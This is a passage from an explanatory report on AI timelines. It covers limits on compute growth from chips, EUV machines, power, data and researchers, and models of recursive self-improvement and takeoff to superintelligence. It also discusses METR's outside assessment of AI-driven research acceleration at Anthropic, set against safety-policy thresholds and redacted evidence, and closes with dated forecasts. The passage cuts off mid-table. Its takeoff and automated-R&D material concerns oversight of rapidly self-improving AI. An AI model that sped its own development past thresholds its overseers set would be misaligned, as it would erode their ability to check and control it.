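Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Without longer runs, 5-fold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers have more room to increase their share of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI used only 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used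 less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But once they use most of it, their computing can grow only as fast as the total.

Chip factories face a similar limit. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of the special memory and packaging these chips need, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced silicon wafers. Phones and other products used most of the remaining wafers, so AI companies could expand production by outbidding phone makers for them.

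That room is shrinking on TSMC's most advanced production lines. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for N3, the process to which most new AI chips are moving. AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and could take 86% in 2027. Taking over the rest would then increase AI's N3 supply by only about 16%, and further growth would have to come from new factories or better chips.

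New chip factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, estimated in March 2026 that about three and a half of these machines must work for a year to supply the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. Those chips require about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering one wafer, and a machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year.

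Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of these machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to around 700. That would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none were used to make chips for phones or PCs. By comparison, all the world's AI data centres drew only tens of gigawatts in late 2025. But the number of machines would grow by only about 20% a year, and Patel expects their supply to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029.

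80,000 Hours, which relies partly on Patel, combines 20% annual growth in chip production with a 30% annual improvement in the chips to get roughly 1.5-fold annual growth in computing (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Chips have improved faster than 30% a year before, but part of that came from calculating with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4 and can't go much lower.

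ASML has expanded its plans since Patel's estimate. It now plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, and says this still won't meet demand, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). If those percentages apply to EUV machines, annual output would reach about 118 in 2028. If output then stayed flat, chipmakers would have nearly 800 machines by the end of 2030, though the total would grow by only about 21% in 2029. ASML is also upgrading old machines and selling faster ones, which Patel left out for simplicity. Growth of 1.5-fold a year may therefore be somewhat too low, but these plans fall far short of what a return to 3-fold would require.

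### Electricity

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. 80,000 Hours estimates that if chip sales stay at their current level, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase by 2030 would bring that to 40% and require a huge number of new power plants.

Epoch AI thinks power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that companies can probably get enough of it after that. They can build solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that don't depend on the grid, and spread a training run over several sites. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. They can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, while a chip factory takes two to three years to build and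 then needs scarce machines. So power is more likely to delay particular projects than to set the long-run growth rate of computing.

### Training data

Under the scaling laws described earlier, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP entirely for pretraining would need about 41 trillion tokens, and one that used 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 580 trillion.

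Epoch AI estimates that there is enough public human writing to continue scaling until at least 2027. In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate data by having the current model solve problems and training the next model on the correct solutions. 80,000 Hours considers the data problem largely solved for this reason.

*Slowdown After 2028* is more sceptical that further reasoning training can substitute for fresh text, because such training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already gained from pretraining. AI's recent solutions to open problems make this limit less plausible in mathematics, but they are weak evidence about work whose results nobody can check quickly. A model may be able to learn some of that work only from records of real projects, which can take years to collect.

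### Researchers

Discoveries get harder as researchers make the easier ones, so keeping up a constant pace takes more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. Neither figure measures the relevant workforce well, since many employees work in sales and many papers have no effect on the best models.

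If the workforce has to double every one to three years, companies will eventually run out of suitable people. 80,000 Hours expects growth to continue easily until the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do much of the research by then.

### What slower growth does to a forecast

Effective compute counts both training compute and gains from better algorithms. If it grows *g*-fold a year before a slowdown and *h*-fold a year afterwards, progress that used to take *t* years will take *t* × ln *g* / ln *h* years. The table shows how long progress that used to take two years would take once training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, assuming that algorithms improved 3-fold a year before the slowdown.

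| Earlier growth in compute | Algorithms still improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 4-fold a year | 3.3 years | 5.3 years | 6.8 years |

80,000 Hours gives similar figures of 3–5 years if growth in compute slows and 5–7 years if growth in the research workforce also slows sharply. The first column is probably too optimistic because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Slowdown After 2028* considers only compute and estimates that another advance as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

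A slowdown would delay the later forecasts most. In the previous section, models are projected to reach month-long software tasks at 80% success in August 2028 if their time horizon doubles every 4 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every 7. A slowdown at the start of 2029 would not change the August 2028 date. If growth in time horizons slowed as much as growth in effective compute does in the bottom row of the table, the early 2030 date would move to between autumn 2030 and summer 2032.

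### Why the chance of AGI is uneven over the decade

Nobody knows how much more effective compute AGI requires, if compute is what it requires. Suppose the answer lies between today's level and a trillion times as much, and that each of the twelve tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. At 12-fold growth a year, developers cover slightly more than one step a year, so the chance of reaching AGI is about 9% each year. If growth falls to 4.5-fold, the chance falls to about 5% a year, and at 2.1-fold to below 3%.

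The range of a trillion is arbitrary, and a narrower one would raise all three figures. If the steps are equally likely, the ratio between the figures depends only on the growth rates. This is why 80,000 Hours thinks the yearly chance will drop substantially if AI can't contribute enough to its own development before about 2028–2032. It also means that a forecaster who sees 2032 pass without AGI should push the expected date later by more than the number of years that have passed.

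The argument is weaker if AGI depends on one missing idea that isn't especially hard to find with existing computers. The chance of finding it each year would then depend on how many people are looking and how many experiments they can run. Both would still be at record levels after their growth slowed, so the chance needn't fall.

### Could AI revenue pay to remove the limits?

Someone would pay to build more chips and power plants if a shortage of them were all that kept AI companies from earning trillions of dollars. Revenue from the leading models, now around $100 billion a year, grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold so far in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. It would reach $1 trillion in about two years if it grew 3-fold a year, or in 16 months at 5.5-fold.

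EUV machines are the scarcest equipment, but they cost little compared with the data centres they make possible. By Patel's figures, the machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Buyers could pay twice as much for the machines and add less than 3% to the total cost.

Money is already speeding up TSMC's expansion. The company plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), compared with about $150 billion over the previous five years by 80,000 Hours' count. It is also trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past (Shanghai Metals Market, *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*).

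But extra spending takes years to produce more chips. ASML won't finish the first phase of its new site until 2029. Its chipmaking machines depend on thousands of suppliers, including the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors and probably has fewer than a thousand people with the skills to do so. Skilled labour also constrains chip factories, according to *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, though the ceiling they give for 2034 is far above the training runs discussed here. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that investors facing uncertain returns will build in stages and wait to see what each stage earns. A surge in revenue in 2028 would therefore increase chip supply more in the early 2030s than in 2029.

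AI revenue is supposed to pay for further progress, but it also depends on that progress. Customers will keep increasing their spending several-fold each year only if models can keep taking on new kinds of work. 80,000 Hours guesses that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, in the sense of being able to do most remote work. So the money to remove the limits is most likely to appear if AI is already close to AGI, and least likely if progress has stalled, which is when the extra chips are most needed.

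### Political limits

Governments could slow AI before any of these shortages do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend, along with a loss of investor confidence and shortages of chips or energy. A war over Taiwan would slow growth more abruptly. 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. Developers could still use the chips they had, and new factories in the United States might restore some supply within a couple of years.

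How long a deliberate slowdown would delay AGI depends on what governments restrict. If they limited only large training runs, manufacturers could keep making chips, and developers might catch up quickly once the limit ended. Limits on chip production would have a longer-lasting effect, because chip factories and the machines they use would take years to build after the limits ended.

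## How much could AI speed up its own development?

If AI does more of the research, a shortage of chips need not slow progress. Suppose growth in computing power falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, but AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that each year brings two years' worth of gains (3 × 3, or 9-fold). Effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 12-fold in 80,000 Hours' example.

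Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build the next one faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that once AI agents automate AI research, many years of progress at the current rate would take only months. In other models, the loop dies out. By late 2026, AI was speeding up work at the leading companies, probably by less than a factor of two at the one outsiders had examined most closely. Nobody knew whether this speedup would lead to further speedups.

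### When the loop would accelerate

Suppose an AI company has AI do all its research, on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on those chips, or cleverer ones. Those researchers then improve the software further, but new ideas also get harder to find.

Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work the company gets from a given amount of computing. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

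To see why, write efficiency as S = Eʳ, where E is the research effort so far. AI does the research, so E grows at a rate proportional to S. It follows that each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
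| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 15.5 years |

If *r* is 2, the doubling times add up to less than 21 months no matter how many doublings there are, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite within two years. Real software would reach some limit first. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing unless the company adds chips. Values just above and just below 1 give fairly similar results for the first few doublings but very different results later.

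Nobody can measure *r* directly, because no company has fully automated its research. Researchers can only infer it by comparing past growth in human research effort with past growth in algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of the efficiency growth are very uncertain. If much of that growth came from using old ideas on bigger computers, as Ho suggested, those gains wouldn't recur on a fixed stock of chips, and an *r* inferred from history would be too high.

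### Models of the loop

Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, built one of the first detailed models. According to the summary in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it splits the development of AI software and hardware into many tasks, and assumes some gap in effective compute between a system that can do 20% of them and one that can do them all. The share of tasks AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine the research input, which a growth formula converts into software efficiency. Software efficiency and training compute then determine how many tasks AI can do next.

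The change is sudden if the gap between 20% and 100% is narrow, and takes years if the gap is wide. With Davidson's original settings, the model's date for AGI was 2040. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson and Houlden later asked the narrower question of how far and how fast software alone could improve once AI does all the research. They based their answer mainly on how quickly the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen, which is close to estimating *r*.

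The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models AI progress in three stages. The first ends with an "Automated Coder", a system that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The second is about "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher at this and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

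The model treats coding and taste separately because they run into different limits. An Automated Coder can set up experiments very quickly, but the company has limited computing power to run them, so further improvements in coding help less and less. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. In the fastest simulations, taste alone drives the acceleration, because AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. This condition is much the same as *r* above 1, except that the researchers get better instead of more numerous.

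In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three. With Lifland's settings, the model's probabilities were 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, called it the best model of its kind, but he trusted its forecast of how soon superintelligence would follow less than its forecast of when an Automated Coder would arrive.

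Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The results depend just as much on the model's structure. The December version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mostly because the group changed how it represented AI's effect on research, and less because of new evidence. In August 2026 the group also accounted for the need to train a new AI model before a company benefits from better software, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecast.

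### Why the authors added coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Model originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the predicted date depends heavily on the answer.

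So they added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They prefer uplift because it has a clearer endpoint. If AI does essentially all the coding, uplift must be very large, and Kokotajlo estimates it at about 20 in that case.

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Other starting points and doubling times give quite different dates:

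| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

Both inputs rely on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. In surveys, their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. They think employees probably exaggerate, but argue that a constant exaggeration would not produce more than three doublings in under a year. That is right, but the exaggeration might grow if employees get more enthusiastic with every release.

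Revenue avoids this problem because it reflects what customers pay for, but it has others. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that revenue trends change all the time and that it's unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. The group was surprised, and somewhat encouraged, that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because each method only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the rest of the model is shared.

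### Why a faster researcher doesn't mean equally fast research

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's working time and AI makes coding 10 times faster. A job that used to take 10 hours would then take 5.5 hours, with 5 hours of other work and half an hour of coding. The whole job would go about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

When code becomes easier to produce, however, people write more of it and choose projects that need more of it, so the proportions of their work change. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that this isn't 8 times as much research, but argues that coding agents alone still more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as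 concise as before. In one common formula, for example, output is the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so 8 times the code gives about 2.8 times the output.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. METR's *Notes* report that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests.

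There is a second gap, between how fast researchers work and how fast the models improve. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive, based on the geometric mean of their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if this applied to all their work, the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, in each hour. The author thought a gain that large across all their work was very unlikely. Even if the staff did work four times as fast, the company would have no more computing power for its experiments.

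### What happened when METR measured developers

In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers felt faster, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, because the trial was small, used AI from early 2025, and involved experts working on code they already knew well, where an assistant has the least to add. The finding about perception remains more relevant. If developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, their estimates of the size of the speedup need independent support.

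Lifland and colleagues report that METR's 2026 follow-up found AI did make developers faster, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, presumably to avoid doing half their tasks without it. This selection problem will get worse as AI improves, so the most reliable way to measure uplift may stop working as uplift becomes large.

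Surveys don't have that problem, but they again depend on people judging their own productivity accurately. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 depending on the wording. Respondents thought this multiplier had been 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. The March 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the trial, although the two involved different people and different work. The upward trend is easier to believe, since results also rose between the trial and its follow-up.

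### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up an AI company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data.

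Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, the efficiency of its training methods, headcount, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and it had the right to redact anything non-public from the published report.

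METR's main measurement is the one mentioned earlier, from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's progress on that index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so comparing them would understate Anthropic's progress.

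The result also depends on models the public had not seen. The Indian Express describes three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project shared this view, despite disagreeing about a good deal. They had initially thought a sharp acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and much of past progress had depended on growth in computing.

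### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would still have risen to about 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). This estimate is rough because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI before October 2025.

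Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI found to improve faster than other models. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from the switch to reasoning models. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

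Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

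The polls and the 1.7 figure could be consistent. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 44% of the work that determines progress, and didn't help with the other 56%, overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. If employees answer the polls with the tasks they give Claude in mind, they could be roughly right about those tasks. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

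### The August risk report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statements on the same question. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,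 research group says*).

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI may speed up research before the company has to respond. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further: she thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Nobody can apply a sharp threshold near 2 with much confidence when the best available measurement has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

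This was METR's second critical review in six months. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized the report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and for neglecting the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

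### Will computing for experiments be the bottleneck?

An AI that writes code in seconds still has to wait for its experiments to run. If a company has ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them will have to wait for chips to become available.

Limited computing for experiments can stop the loop from accelerating. Suppose research effort is the product of the square roots of labour and computing. Doubling labour alone then gives only half a doubling of effort, so the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than above 1. If labour can't substitute for computing at all, extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

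People who expect a fast takeoff reply that researchers can make better use of the chips they have. Better research taste means fewer wasted experiments, which is why it carries so much weight in the AI Futures Model. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could shift towards research that needs less computing. More efficient software also reduces the computing needed for many experiments. These replies are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much these changes would speed up AI development.

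METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding also comes from a period when Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, as it might after 2028.

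### Are the gains limited to tidy tasks?

METR's doubling applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The loop depends on some of those messy abilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals. Choosing what to work on is a large part of what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill that drives its fastest scenarios. So AI progress on benchmarks could keep accelerating while people still made the decisions that limit the pace of research.

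METR replies that its figure could also be too low. The index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effect in the real world, some growth rates had recently risen further, and automating more research tasks could speed things up again. AI also doesn't need good taste to be useful. Carrying out experiments is a large share of the work, and a researcher whose experiments take a day instead of a week can test far more of their own ideas. That kind of help can plausibly explain a doubling but not an explosion, because the supply of human judgement stays fixed.

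### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. It conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. McCandlish shared many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding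 up the research by an amount that is hard to determine.

The argument about a roadmap is a fair reason to keep methods secret from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government or a second group of reviewers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, and thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. METR was more guarded, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

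Public models allow a partial check. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score rose by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. That is 1.1 to 1.4 times the earlier pace, depending on the baseline. This is in line with METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies and well short of a doubling. But the companies' strongest models are added to this index late or never, so an acceleration inside a company would appear there only after a delay.

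## What do forecasters expect by 2030 and 2035?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Six months earlier, the typical expert on a large panel expected AGI around 2050. Forecasts of particular abilities are easier to check, and some forecasts for 2030 have already come true.

### Abilities that Epoch AI expected by 2030

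Epoch AI's projections for 2030 cover abilities as well as computing. Its researchers extended trends in benchmark results up to 2025, across several fields, to estimate which benchmarks AI would solve by 2030. Google DeepMind commissioned the work.

In software, forecasters expected AI to fix faults and add features without help, and to write complex scientific programs from a plain-language description, as long as the problem was well defined. The best models of 2026 already do much of this. One of Epoch's benchmarks uses AI research tasks that take people about eight hours, and by September the best models had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. The models are still unreliable on real projects, as OpenAI's data on its own researchers show.

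In mathematics, Epoch expected an assistant that could flesh out a mathematician's proof sketch or intuition. Leading mathematicians disagreed about how soon AI would produce its own results. AI solved hundreds of important open problems in October 2026, so Epoch's projection was more than three years too slow.

The biology projections are more modest. Epoch expected AI to answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by 2030, and to predict how small molecules bind to proteins within a few years. Predicting whether any two proteins interact would take longer, because existing methods gave too many false positives. Epoch also expected that few if any drugs approved by 2030 would have benefited from AI tools, even those available in 2025. Faster AI progress would do little to change that, because drugs still need laboratory work and clinical trials.

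Epoch predicted that AI assistants would eventually make scientists 10–20% more productive at the tasks they help with, taking software engineering as a guide. It's hard to say whether that is too low, because METR's 2026 follow-up trial of programmers gave results in roughly that range, while its survey suggested much larger gains.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, describe four courses that AI could take. They used evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and Russell, and declined to give probabilities. To make the scenarios concrete, they extended METR's time horizons from a starting point of 137 minutes for software tasks:

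| Scenario | Assumption about time horizons | Software tasks at 50% success, mid-2030 | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They stop at double the 2025 level | 4 hours | Much like those of 2025, with people supplying detailed prompts and checking the work |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Useful assistants that need clear tasks and review of important decisions |
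| Progress continues | They double every 7 months | 24 days | Able to do many month-long digital projects under broad human direction |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month | As good as people or better at most or all cognitive work |

A month in these projections is 43,830 minutes, so a day means 24 hours of work. The 24 days in the third scenario are 576 hours of work, or about three and a half ordinary working months.

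In the first scenario, AI stops improving at a 50% horizon of four hours, but after another year of progress the horizon is already 16 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumed. Starting from 16 hours in September 2026, models would reach the second scenario's 48 hours in spring 2027 if horizons kept doubling every 4 months, or in August 2027 if they returned to the older trend of doubling every 7. They would reach 576 hours, the level of "progress continues", between mid-2028 and autumn 2029. In software, AI would therefore reach that level early even on the older trend.

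Other abilities lag behind. Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. Systems from late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. Even if progress continues, the 2030 systems would score only 3 on social interaction, handling objects and robotics. The time AI can drive a car without a person taking over has doubled only every 20 months. AI might easily match the third scenario in programming and the second in robotics.

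The experts mostly expected something between "progress slows" and "progress continues", but with little confidence. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The experts expected quick gains in mathematics, programming and other structured reasoning. They were less hopeful about creativity, long-term planning and open-ended work with people, where mistakes compound and much of the necessary knowledge is tacit.

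The fourth scenario's date depends heavily on the arbitrary assumption that each doubling is 10% faster than the last. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that AI would reach that scenario's level in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doublings did not speed up at all. There isn't enough data to tell which of these rates is right.

The UK's Government Office for Science has also published a set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from a slowdown, with less disruption than expected, to a take-off. These too are planning tools, not predictions.

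### Forecasts with dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi responds to them in *Quickly, There's No Time*. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes three lectures by Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the view of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Benjamin Todd gives rough odds in the 80,000 Hours guide.

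The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the outlier. It regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's latest AGI forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Source | Date of forecast | What it is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer, on their own, to the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
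| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano and Wiblin | November 2026 | Much faster gains in ability, as AI automates AI research | Likely within one or two years |
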